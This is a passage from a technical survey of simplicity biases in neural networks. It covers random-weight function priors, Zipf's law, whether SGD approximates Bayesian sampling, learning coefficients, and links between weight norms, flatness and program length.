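The coding of the inputs also matters. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) considers a threshold unit with *n* inputs that are 0 or 1 and no bias term. It proves that the number of ones in the unit's truth table is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, provided that flipping the sign of any weight doesn't change the weight's distribution. The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and shows that each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns gives a different number of ones. Few functions have very few ones, so each of those functions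 gets a larger share of the probability on average. Unlike the argument from description lengths, this proves that a bias exists.

With two inputs and weights drawn independently from the same bell curve, this unit computes OR with probability 1/4 and AND with probability 0. It can't compute AND because both weights would have to be negative or zero for each input alone to give 0, and then the two inputs together would also give 0. AND and OR differ only by exchanging the roles of 0 and 1, so their program lengths can hardly account for the difference in probability.

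### Depth in a layered machine

A single unit can't show the effect of depth. In *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, Fink (2026) solves a deep model exactly. The model has *k* binary inputs and *k* nodes at every level except the top, which has one. Each node computes a random function of the *k* values from the level below, and all 2^(2ᵏ) possible functions are equally likely.

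Adding a new level at the bottom shows the effect of depth. The new level sends each input to a random pattern of *k* bits, independently of the others. If the old machine output 1 for a fraction *r* of the patterns, each entry in the new truth table is 1 with probability *r*. The number of ones therefore drifts randomly as levels are added, and if it reaches zero or the maximum, it stays there.

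The companion paper, *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine* (Fink, 2026), gives the exact results for two inputs, here as decimals:

| Each function of this kind | Ones in truth table | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 or 4 | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.249 | 0.312 |
| AND-type | 1 or 3 | 0.063 | 0.053 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| Copy or reverse one input; XOR and its negation | 2 | 0.063 | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.023 |

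This ranking differs from the threshold unit's. Here a function's probability depends only on the number of ones in its truth table, so AND is more probable than copying an input, while XOR and copying an input are equally probable.

With more inputs, depth has two effects. Among the non-constant functions, every number of ones becomes roughly equally likely, as in the threshold unit without a bias. The probability of a function with *w* ones then approaches 2^(−I), where I is the number of bits needed to state *w* and then pick out one of the truth tables with *w* ones. Depth also shifts probability to the two constant functions, but more slowly, so the first effect has time to develop. At a depth of order 2ᵏ levels the constants start to dominate, and in the limit the only possible functions are "always true" and "always false", which are equally likely.

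In a later abstract, Fink describes the first stage as a move towards algorithmic probability. That description is accurate only if I stands in for Kolmogorov complexity, but I measures only one kind of regularity, an imbalance between zeros and ones. With seven inputs, a truth table with a single 1 has an I of about 14 bits. Parity and the function that copies the first input each have 64 ones and 64 zeros, so each has an I of about 131 bits, the same as a typical random table with 64 ones. Both functions have very short programs, yet this machine makes them slightly less probable than they would be if all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely.

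The result proves that composing random functions can create a strong bias without training, but the bias is towards lopsided truth tables rather than short programs. The nodes in Fink's construction also differ from those of a neural network, since they can compute any function of the level below, including XOR. Fink leaves the version with threshold units as an open problem.

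## Simplicity biases measured in neural networks

In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(*f*) for a network with seven binary inputs, one binary output and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, which output zero when their summed input is negative. They sampled up to 10¹⁰ random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. If all 2¹²⁸ possible functions were equally probable, the chance of seeing any function twice in a sample of that size would be below one in 10¹⁸.

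Instead, the probabilities closely followed a curve in which the *r*-th most probable function has probability 1/(88.7 *r*). That is about 1% for the first function and one in 89,000 for the thousandth. The curve has no free parameters, because 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸, the value that makes the probabilities add up to about 1. If the curve holds down to the last function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. However, a sample of 10¹⁰ can show only the first ten or so orders of magnitude, and the rest is extrapolation.

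All the high-probability functions had truth tables with low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Probability also fell as the size of the function's smallest Boolean formula increased, and as the output became more sensitive to changes in the input, by two different measures. These complexity measures correlate with each other, but each fails to capture some regularities that others capture.

The researchers found a similar relation in a four-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. They treated each labelling of 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs as a function and measured its complexity by the critical sample ratio, the fraction of photographs that have a differently labelled input close by. More probable labellings had lower ratios.

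### Order and chaos

These correlations do not show that the bias makes trained networks predict well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by varying the strength of the bias. They drew 10⁸ random weight settings for a ten-layer network on the same seven-bit problem. Its units applied tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. They varied σ_w, a parameter that sets the spread of the random weights, from 1 to 8.

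In the ordered regime, where σ_w is small, each layer shrinks the difference between two similar inputs, so they usually get the same output. In the chaotic regime, where σ_w is large, most units output values near −1 or 1, and a small change can flip them. Differences then grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs. In ReLU networks, P(*f*) barely depended on σ_w. Doubling everything that enters a ReLU unit doubles its output, so larger weights mostly rescale the final sum without changing its sign.

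Chris Mingard's Oxford thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), gives the slope *a* in the bound P(*f*) ≲ 2^(−*a*K̃(*f*)) as *a* = 1 for the ordered regime and *a* < 1 for the chaotic one.

A slightly smaller *a* has a large effect because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. Multiplying this number by the probability of each function gives all the functions of complexity K a total probability of about 2^((1−*a*)K). We can compare functions of complexity 20 with functions of complexity 120:

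| *a* | One simple function against one complex function | All the simple functions against all the complex ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable | Equally probable |
| 0.8 | 2⁸⁰ times as probable | About a millionth as probable |
| 0 | Equally probable | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times as probable |

With *a* = 0.8, the prior still strongly favours each simple function over each complex one, but a random draw almost always gives a complex one. Mingard and colleagues found that at σ_w = 1, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity. At σ_w = 8, complex functions dominated their sample, even though they estimated that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. The value of *a* depends on the units of the complexity estimate, since doubling every K̃ would halve *a*. The flat totals at σ_w = 1 do not depend on the units, so they are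 better evidence than the value of *a* that the bias offsets the growth in the number of functions.

The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64, with 1,000 random starts for each target function. On simple targets, networks that started at σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than those that started at σ_w = 8. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both groups did badly. A learner that chose uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance. The function found most often in training was typically simpler than the target when σ_w = 1 and more complex when σ_w = 8.

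In another test, they discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit. Once the limit exceeded the target's complexity, raising it made the uniform learner steadily worse. Raising the limit made little difference at σ_w = 1, since those networks rarely found more complex functions. In 10,000 samples, the σ_w = 1 network gave no solutions with complexity above about 70, and the σ_w = 8 network gave none below that level.

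The measured prior also predicted the results of training. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs agrees with *m* random training examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. For ε = 0.1 and *m* = 64, this is about 0.1%. Bayes' rule therefore suggests

P(K | data) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))ᵐ,

where P(K) is the total prior probability of functions with complexity K, and ε(K) is the error of the most accurate among them. This formula reproduced the main trends in the complexity of the functions that trained networks found, for both values of σ_w and several sizes of training set. Here, at least, counting functions from random weights was enough to predict roughly what gradient descent would do.

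Exact counts are impossible for images, but the pattern was similar. The researchers trained networks on 1,000 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on 5,000 from CIFAR-10. Raising σ_w or adding layers increased test error, and random weights with a larger σ_w gave labellings with a higher critical sample ratio. When they corrupted a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels, which makes the target more complex, the more strongly biased networks lost much of their advantage.

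### Zipf's law

The curve that Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted follows Zipf's law, under which probability is inversely proportional to rank. The linguist George Zipf made the law famous by finding it in word frequencies. Mingard explains why the law should appear when *a* = 1. If about 2ᴷ functions have complexity K, a function of that complexity has a rank of about 2ᴷ. Its probability is about 2⁻ᴷ, so probability times rank is roughly constant.

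The thesis reports the same law for fully connected, convolutional and graph networks and for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Each test used 10⁸ random settings of a network and counted how often each two-class labelling of 20 or 100 inputs appeared. With 20 inputs, the law held down to nearly the lowest-ranked of the roughly one million possible labellings. With 100 inputs, most of the 10³⁰ labellings can't be observed. But if the law holds for all of them, it fixes the height of the frequency curve at the ranks that do appear, and the measured height matched. An exponent of 1.1 instead of 1 would have made that height seven times as large.

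Zipf's law describes how unequal the probabilities are, but not which functions are most probable. Mingard finds that different architectures rank functions differently, and that a prior can follow the law while containing no information about the structure of the inputs. He also proves that the probability m(*x*) from the coding theorem approximately follows Zipf's law, up to a factor that grows only as a power of K(*x*). Networks and the universal machine therefore both approximately follow the law, but this is weak evidence that they favour the same functions.

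The law does matter for learning. Suppose P(*f*) is proportional to 1/rank^α, and a Bayesian learner sees the labels of a fraction *q* of the inputs. Assume the best possible ranking, with functions closer to the target always ranked higher. Allowing more errors on the unseen inputs lowers each function's prior probability but greatly increases the number of functions that fit. If α is below 1, the increase in number wins at first, and the typical error settles at the ε that solves

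ln(1/ε − 1) = α ln(1/((1 − *q*)ε) − 1).

If the learner is trained on half the inputs, the error is 29% for α = 0.5 and about 0.2% for α = 0.9, and it falls to zero at α = 1. When some labels may be wrong, a steeper prior can instead fail to fit targets to which it gives low probability. Deep tanh networks in the chaotic regime had exponents below 1 on MNIST, and those with lower exponents had lower test accuracy.

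### Whether training follows volume

Valle Pérez and colleagues also turned volume into a guarantee about test error. It applies to a learner that draws random weights until they fit the training data. Let P(U) be the probability that random weights fit all *m* training labels. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, the learner's expected error ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2*m*/δ)] / (*m* − 1).

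If random weights fit 10,000 labels with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, then at δ = 0.05 the expected error is at most 9.6%. Applying this to real training requires assuming that stochastic gradient descent samples almost uniformly from the weights that fit the data.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested that assumption. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, with 10,000 MNIST images for training and 100 for testing. They treated each possible labelling of the 100 test images as a function, which gives about 10³⁰ functions. Their network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units each. They trained it a million times, each time from new random weights, and stopped each run when the network first fitted every training label.

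For comparison, the researchers needed random weights that fit the same labels. Drawing weights at random until a set fit all 10,000 labels would take far too long, so they used a Gaussian process instead. In an infinitely wide network with random weights, the outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The researchers used a formula to update this distribution to account for the training labels, then drew a million samples from it.

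The two methods found 913 functions in common. These accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each, and the probabilities the two methods gave to each of these functions typically differed by less than a factor of ten. Average test error was 1.88% after training and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The two methods' probabilities were also strongly correlated for other versions of gradient descent, a convolutional network on pictures of clothing, and a recurrent network on film reviews.

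Similar accuracy alone doesn't explain the close match with the Gaussian process, although any two accurate learners could be expected to agree on most of these images. Mingard and colleagues found that mistakes on different images were roughly independent, so the comparison is close to comparing 100 error rates, one for each image. But they also tested the neural tangent kernel, an idealisation of gradient descent in which the network is infinitely wide and the steps are infinitely small. Its average error was 1.69%, yet the functions it found accounted for only 65.8% of the training runs.

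Random search avoids the infinite-width approximation. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) drew weights at random until a network fitted its training set. The networks found this way predicted about as well as trained ones. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) note in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* that the method can handle only a few dozen training examples. If each new label halves the chance of a fit, fitting 30 examples takes about a billion draws.

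Buzaglo and colleagues proved that random search can generalise on larger problems too. They assume that a narrow "teacher" network produces the labels, and that each weight of a wider "student" takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. Let *p* be the chance that random weights make the student compute the teacher's function. The search then needs about 1/*p* attempts at most, so in effect it chooses from 1/*p* candidates drawn before anyone saw the data. Few wrong candidates in such a list will fit many examples by luck. The student's error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples exceeds

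[ln(1/*p*) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε.

The student's redundancy makes *p* surprisingly large. Suppose there are 100 inputs, the student has one hidden layer of 1,000 units, the teacher has five hidden units, and no unit has a bias term. Five of the student's units must match the teacher's, which fixes 500 incoming weights and five outgoing ones. The other 995 units have no effect if their outgoing weights are zero, whatever their incoming weights are. So only 1,500 of the student's 101,000 weights need particular values. With Q = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 21,000 examples, while a bound that counts all the student's weights requires about 1.4 million.

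A function is "simple" here if a narrow network can compute it. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that narrow networks are not quite the same as short programs, although small networks can directly encode small logic circuits. It is also unclear whether narrow teachers exist for real tasks. For one standard image classifier, Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that the theorem could guarantee an error below 30% on the ImageNet photographs if a teacher with about 241,000 weights existed. They can't check whether one exists, because training might fail to find it.

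### Where the agreement fails

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* concludes that it almost is, and later work has made the exceptions clearer. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) concludes that training real networks probably does not sample exactly from the Bayesian posterior. Gradient descent with carefully chosen random noise would eventually do so, but only after an unrealistically long time. It is more plausible that training chooses among low-loss weights in a reasonably fair way, so that functions with more volume still have the advantage.

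Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stages of training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are hard to reach. Under suitable training settings, the weights settle into a modified Bayesian posterior that accounts for which regions are accessible. Mingard finds another departure from Bayesian sampling in the earlier experiments, where training usually exaggerates the prior's biases and makes functions that are already common under Bayesian sampling even more common. At large learning rates, the prior that would best explain the trained networks was steeper than Zipf's law.

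The Gaussian process also fails when networks learn features. A feature here is a quantity that the last hidden layer computes and the output layer combines with others. In very wide networks with the usual settings, the hidden layers hardly change during training, so the network mostly learns how to combine features it already had by chance. Narrower networks have to learn new ones. In one of the thesis's experiments on MNIST, a convolutional network needed about 1,000 units in its last hidden layer to fit the training data when its hidden layers were random and frozen, but 20 were enough when all the layers could learn.

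Mingard saw the effect on predictions with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The Gaussian process and the trained networks had similar overall accuracy but made different mistakes. The Gaussian process misclassified two of the images about 75% of the time, while the trained networks did so about 5% of the time. He concludes that P(*f*) isn't enough to explain generalisation. The result doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the comparison used an infinitely wide network. Random weights that fit the data in a finite network could also have useful features, but nobody can sample such weights at this scale.

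When the prior is bad, trained networks can also have lower error than samples from it. At σ_w = 5, single samples from the Gaussian process for a tanh network on MNIST had an average error of 41%. A majority vote over many samples would have reduced this to about 10%. Trained networks had an error of 9.8%, so each behaved more like the vote than like a single sample.

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), Das, Beneventano and colleagues directly tested whether the effects of initialization survive training. They trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 and varied only the scale of its initial weights. With plain stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate, every scale gave more than 99.5% accuracy on the training images, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data made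 almost no difference.

| Training method | Gap in test accuracy between the best and worst scales, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, low learning rate | 26.5 |
| Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight | 4.3 |
| Well-tuned gradient descent | 0.0 |

The well-tuned version used a higher learning rate, momentum, a penalty on large weights, and altered copies of the training images. It reached 94.2% at both scales.

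Das and colleagues interpret the gap as a measure of how much of the initial bias remains after training. But their networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard average and spread. Multiplying a layer's weights by a constant therefore leaves the network's initial answers almost unchanged, so P(*f*) should be nearly the same at every scale. If so, the 26-point gap comes from how the scale affects training, and volume alone can't predict how well a network will perform.

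These results are compatible with the seven-bit experiments. Mingard and colleagues distinguish two questions: why large networks generalise at all, and why some generalise better than others. There is good evidence that volume explains the first, at least for small problems and wide networks. For the second, the training method can matter as much as the prior, or more.

### Frequency, sensitivity and the order of learning

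Other experiments measure simplicity without using P(*f*). In one, a function counts as simple if it varies slowly. Rahaman and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the low frequencies first, even when the high-frequency waves had larger amplitudes.

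The thesis gives the standard explanation for networks whose features stay fixed. The target can be split into independent components, each with a number ρ that depends on the features. With squared-error loss and learning rate η, the network has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ηρ*t*) of a component after training time *t*. By the time it has learned 95% of one component, it has learned only 26% of another whose ρ is a tenth as large. In standard wide networks, slowly varying components tend to have larger ρ. This is a bias in the order of learning, so its effect on the final function depends partly on when training stops.

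Kalimeris and colleagues (2019) used a different standard in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, where a function is simple if a weaker type of model can match its predictions. They compared a network during training with a linear classifier, which only takes a weighted sum of the inputs. Early in training, the linear classifier could account for almost all of the network's accuracy. Later the network learned patterns that no linear classifier can express, while largely keeping what it had already learned.

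A common measure of a Boolean function's complexity is its sensitivity, the average number of input bits that change the output when flipped individually. A constant function has sensitivity 0, a function that copies one input has sensitivity 1, and parity has the maximum. Bhattamishra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, found that transformers with random weights compute less sensitive functions than recurrent networks. After training, both tended towards low-sensitivity functions. When the target depended on only a few of many inputs, transformers generalised almost perfectly even with some wrong labels, while recurrent networks fitted the errors.

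A preference for simple functions can also do harm. Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined each picture of a car or truck to a handwritten digit, 0 for cars and 1 for trucks, so that either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks relied almost entirely on the digit, and their accuracy fell to about chance when the researchers randomised the digits in the test images. "Simple" here describes a cue in the data, and a cue is simpler if it can separate the classes with a less complicated decision boundary.

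Teney and colleagues (2024) traced much of the bias in random networks to the activation function. In *Neural Redshift*, they measured simplicity by frequency, polynomial degree and how well the outputs compress. ReLU networks remained biased towards simple functions by these measures even with large weights, while tanh and sine networks produced more complex functions as the weights grew. This agrees with the seven-bit experiments, in which σ_w changed the bias of tanh networks but not ReLU networks.

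In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney and colleagues used a learning procedure to find an activation function for each task. For image recognition, the best functions it found were almost identical to ReLU and its close variants. For tables of data, some regression problems and some arithmetic tasks, it found activation functions that shifted the prior toward complexity and improved the predictions. Learned activation functions also helped in cases like the digits and vehicles, where the simplest cue is the wrong one to use.

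## Weight norms, flat regions and program length

The experiments so far measured simplicity by compression, formula size, frequency or sensitivity, not by program length, which no computer can calculate in general. But mathematicians have proved that, under strict conditions, program length is connected to how large a network's weights are and how flat the loss is around them. Most of these results don't show what training finds.

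### The learning coefficient

Let E(*w*) be the extra log loss per data point when a network's weights are set to *w* instead of their best possible values. The region around the best setting where E(*w*) is at most ε shrinks as ε does. Suppose the network has one weight, between −1 and 1. If E(*w*) = *w*², the region runs from −√ε to √ε, so its share of the range is ε^(1/2). If E(*w*) = *w*⁴, the share is ε^(1/4). For ε = 1/10,000, the shares are 1% and 10%.

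The exponent is the learning coefficient, λ, so λ is 1/2 for *w*² and 1/4 for *w*⁴. A smaller λ means a flatter region with more volume. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe showed how λ determines what a Bayesian learner pays for not knowing the best weights. Let Z_n be the probability that the learner gives to *n* data points when it averages over all weights according to its prior. In the form that Troiani and Murfet use, Watanabe's formula is

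−ln Z_n = *n*L_n(*w*₀) + λ ln *n* − (*m* − 1) ln ln *n* + O(1),

where L_n(*w*₀) is the average log loss of the best setting on those data. The multiplicity *m* is 1 in both examples. It can exceed 1 where flat valleys cross, as they do for E = *w*₁²*w*₂², and the region is then slightly larger.

The logarithm appears because an extra loss of 1/*n* per data point adds up to only one unit over *n* points. The data can therefore hardly tell apart the settings with E(*w*) below 1/*n*. These settings make up a share of about *n*^(−λ) of the prior, and minus the logarithm of that share is λ ln *n*. Natural logarithms give the cost in nats, which are 1.44 bits each. For a million data points and a uniform prior, the formula comes close to the exact cost:

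| E(*w*) | λ | λ ln *n* | Exact cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*² | 1/2 | 6.91 | 7.03 |
| *w*⁴ | 1/4 | 3.45 | 3.55 |

Curvature matters less than the exponent. If E(*w*) is 100*w*² instead of *w*², the valley is ten times narrower, which adds 2.3 nats however many data points there are, but λ is still 1/2.

If there are *d* weights and each adds its own squared term to E, then λ = *d*/2. Such models are called regular, and classical statistics is mostly about them. Neural networks are not regular, because many weight settings compute the same function, and a weight that has no effect adds nothing to λ. λ also depends on the data, so the same architecture can have a small λ for one source and a large λ for another. Watanabe's formula assumes that the data points are independent draws from a single source, and it describes Bayesian averaging rather than gradient descent.

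### Flat regions and compression

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses this volume to construct a code. A sender and a receiver share an architecture. The sender names a setting of the weights, then uses that setting's predictions to encode the data. Naming a setting to within an error ε takes log₂(1/*v*) bits, where *v* is the share of the total volume that lies within ε of it. A small ε makes the name long, but a large one wastes bits on every data point, and the best balance is an ε of about 1/*n*. If the network can represent the true source exactly, the whole message is then longer than a code based on that source by λ log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n*, plus a constant.

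With two weights, for example, naming a setting to within an error of 1/256 takes about 8 bits if λ = 1, about 4 if one weight has no effect, and about 2 if the geometry is degenerate enough for λ to be 1/4.

They tested the connection on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with up to 6.9 billion weights. At various stages of training, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss had risen by 0.5. To estimate λ, they took a random walk close to the trained weights and measured the average rise in loss. Models with a larger estimated λ needed more levels, and over much of training the relation was nearly linear, with an R² of 0.98.

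This evidence is weaker than it looks from the figure, because both quantities rise as training goes on and the fitted lines leave out some stages. Urdshals and colleagues also warn that the estimates depend on the method's settings and probably differ from the true λ, which nobody knows for large transformers. Rounding is also a crude kind of compression, because it treats each weight separately, whereas a program could exploit any pattern among them.

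### A Bayesian learner inside the Solomonoff prior

M includes samplers, which are programs that generate data from random input. A sampler can't imitate a Bayesian learner by first drawing real-valued weights from the prior and then generating data from the resulting network, because the weights have infinitely many digits and it would never finish drawing them. Stopping after a fixed number of digits doesn't work either, since longer data require more precise weights. Building a separate machine for each data length *n* would require specifying *n*, which usually adds about log *n* bits, as large as the kind of term under study.

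Troiani and Murfet solve this with a single machine that draws the weights gradually:

1. It starts with the whole weight space as one cell and produces the first data point from the model at the cell's centre.
2. Before data point *t*, it divides the cell and picks one of the parts at random, according to the prior. It repeats this until the cell is so small that moving within it changes the log probability of any data point by at most 1/*t*².
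3. It produces data point *t* from the model at the centre of the current cell, then returns to step 2 for the next one.

In the example with two weights, the machine picks one of four quadrants before the second data point, and one of sixteen parts of that quadrant before the third. The errors add up to at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64 nats, so the machine's probability for any data, however long, is between 0.19 and 5.2 times Z_n. The proof requires a computable model whose probabilities change smoothly with the weights and never fall below some fixed positive number.

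M dominates this machine, as it does every other, so −ln M(*x*) is at most −ln Z_n plus a constant. When Watanabe's conditions also hold, this gives

−ln M(*x*) ≤ *n*L_n(*w*₀) + λ ln *n* − (*m* − 1) ln ln *n* + O(1).

The constant covers the description of the architecture and its prior, and does not grow with the data.

The inequality does not hold in reverse. Suppose the model is a coin whose bias can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, with a uniform prior, and the true bias is exactly 0.7. Here λ is 1/2, so the Bayesian learner's extra loss, compared with someone who knows the bias, grows without limit and is typically about 20 bits after a trillion tosses. M includes a short program with 0.7 written into it, so its extra loss never exceeds that program's length. The gap is far larger on the binary digits of π, where the coin model loses about one bit per digit forever, while M's total loss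 stays below the length of a program that computes π.

So if a network predicts some data well and has a small λ, M will also predict them well, up to the constant. The theorem does not imply the converse, that the network will predict well whenever M does, and we would need the converse to show that the network approximates Solomonoff induction.

In *From SLT to AIT*, Lucius Bushnaq tries to prove results in both directions. He bounds how much worse a Bayesian learner with a network's prior can predict than any one setting of the weights, even if the data points are not independent. Let *v* be the share of the prior's volume made up of settings that, on every possible input, give each answer a log probability within ε bits of the chosen setting's. Over N predictions, the learner's total log loss is then at most log₂(1/*v*) + Nε bits higher than the chosen setting's. For example, if *v* is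 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and ε is 0.001, the difference is at most 1,100 bits over 100,000 predictions.

To also compete with every short program, the network would need to give each one a large enough volume. Bushnaq thinks this probably doesn't hold for every architecture. His definition of a network is broad enough to include families of polynomials, which cannot run general programs. He had expected it to hold for any architecture that can simulate a computer. But the proof for transformers that write out intermediate steps was harder than he thought, and he suspects that an architecture may need another property too.

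### Flat does not mean short

Unused parts of a program behave like weights that have no effect, so short programs tend to have a small λ. But a longer program that corrects its own errors can have a smaller λ than a shorter one.

Suppose a machine has probability *w* of misreading one bit of a program each time it reads the bit, and a misreading makes the output wrong. If we score the program by the square of its error probability, E(*w*) = *w*² and λ is 1/2. If the program instead reads the bit three times and takes a majority vote, the output is wrong only if at least two readings are wrong, which happens with probability about 3*w*². E(*w*) is then about 9*w*⁴, and λ falls to 1/4.

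The saving applies to every bit that the vote protects. A program of 1,000 necessary bits, each with its own probability of misreading, has a λ of 500. With voting, this falls to 250, plus 1/2 for each unprotected bit in the voting routine. If the routine adds 100 such bits, the program grows to 1,100 bits but its λ falls to 300. Because both programs fit the data equally well, a Bayesian learner that starts with a smooth prior over these error probabilities will come to prefer the longer one, which has the lower λ. Nobody knows whether neural network training also favors error correction.

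### Small weights and short programs

Engineers often use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step, because it tends to improve predictions on new data. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proposes that it helps because, for one kind of network, small weights are nearly equivalent to short programs.

The network is a looped transformer, which applies the same layer again and again and gains one more position of working memory each time. With no limit on the number of loops, it can run any program. Its weights are multiples of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum. Let N(*f*) be the smallest possible weight norm of such a network that computes *f*. The norm here is the sum of the weights' sizes, each raised to a power *p* ≥ 1, in units that make a weight of size δ count as 1. The theorem is that

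N(*f*) ~ K(*f*)/log₂ K(*f*),

where K(*f*) is the length of the shortest program for *f*, and the sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(*f*) grows.

To show that the norm can't be any smaller, Musat turns a network into a program. Each nonzero weight adds at least 1 to the norm, so a network with norm N has at most N nonzero weights. Deleting every unit whose incoming weights are all zero leaves at most about N units. Each weight's position then takes about log₂ N bits to specify, and its value takes only a few more because the precision is fixed. Adding a fixed program that simulates the network gives a description of *f* about N log₂ N bits long. K(*f*) can't be much larger than this, so N must be at least about K(*f*)/log₂ K(*f*).

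This description also limits the error on new data. If a network fits a million independent examples perfectly and has a description of 10,000 bits, then with 95% confidence its error rate is at most about 1%, however many zero weights it contains.

The other half of the proof turns a program into a network. Musat stores the program in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights, because the value of each weight can hold only a few bits. For example, there are about 175 million ways to place four nonzero weights in a 16 × 16 table, so their positions can store 27 bits, or nearly seven per weight. In a larger table, each nonzero weight can store more bits. A small circuit reads the table entry by entry and copies the program into working memory, where another fixed part of the network runs it. For a program of *n* bits, the table needs about *n*/log₂ *n* nonzero weights, and the reading circuit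 adds comparatively few.

The approximation becomes accurate very slowly as programs get longer. For a program of 2²⁰ bits, or about a million, the formula gives a norm of about 52,000. With Musat's choice of table size, the stored program alone takes about 387,000 nonzero weights, more than seven times that figure. Even at 2¹⁰⁰ bits, the construction uses about a third more than the formula gives. The theorem is therefore better evidence about how the smallest norm grows than about the norm of any particular network.

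Musat also proves that weight decay can compress data almost optimally. The proof assumes that training minimises the log loss plus a penalty proportional to the norm, and that it finds the best solution over all weights and network sizes. The total description length is the length of the shortest program for that solution plus its log loss on the data. As the task becomes more complex, the ratio of this total to the smallest possible total tends to 1. The penalty per unit of norm has to be about log₂ B, where B is the smallest possible total in bits. Nobody would know B in advance, but a rough guess is enough, since increasing B from one million to two million raises the penalty only from about 20 to 21.

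### Random weights

A Bayesian learner averages over all networks instead of looking for the single best one, so its behaviour depends on the total probability the prior gives each function. For programs that print a string and stop, the coding theorem shows that a string's total probability is within a constant factor of the probability of its shortest program. Musat looked for a similar result for looped transformers but found an obstacle.

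Suppose all the weights are independent draws from one distribution, and the network becomes infinitely large. (The distribution may change as the network grows.) There are two cases, depending on the average number of nonzero weights:

- If the average grows without limit, the actual number almost always stays near the average. The probability that the norm is below any given limit then tends to zero.
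- If the average stays finite, the nonzero weights are so scattered that they almost never connect. To produce any output, a network needs at least one unit with both a nonzero incoming weight and a nonzero weight leading to the output. With an average of 100 nonzero weights among a billion, the probability that a network ever outputs a symbol or halts is at most about 1 in 50,000.

In the limit, such a prior gives almost all its probability either to networks with large norms or to networks that never output anything. Solomonoff's prior instead gives every program a fixed positive weight.

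A prior that falls exponentially with the norm does not help, because its total probability would be infinite. About 2^(N log₂ N) functions have a norm of at most N, and this number grows too fast for any exponential penalty on N to offset.

The negative result is only partial. A network with a large norm can still compute a simple function, so priors of the first kind might favour short programs in some other way, which Musat leaves open. The result also concerns infinitely large looped networks with independent weights, so it does not contradict the measurements on finite networks without loops, where random weights clearly favoured simple functions. But it does show that a prior that favours small weights does not automatically favour short programs.

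### Networks without loops

An ordinary network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it resembles a circuit more than a program. A circuit consists of AND, OR and NOT gates, and its size is the number of gates. It has no loops, so repeating a step may require another copy of its gates.

In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) connects circuit size to the weights of residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input. These networks compute functions with real-valued outputs, which circuits can only approximate. If the number of gates grows as ε^(−γ) when the permitted error ε shrinks, halving the error multiplies the number of gates by 2^γ. Jacot's results cover functions with γ > 2. He calls this regime "harder than Monte Carlo" because halving the error of an average of random samples takes only four times as many samples.

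In this regime, combining many functions takes a circuit at most a constant factor larger than the functions need separately. The circuit can approximate the combination by sampling the functions at random, using small, rough versions of many of them and precise versions of a few. The functions that need circuits below a given size therefore form an almost convex set, meaning that averages of its members nearly stay inside it. Convexity makes optimisation much easier, whereas finding the smallest circuit is normally a very hard search problem.

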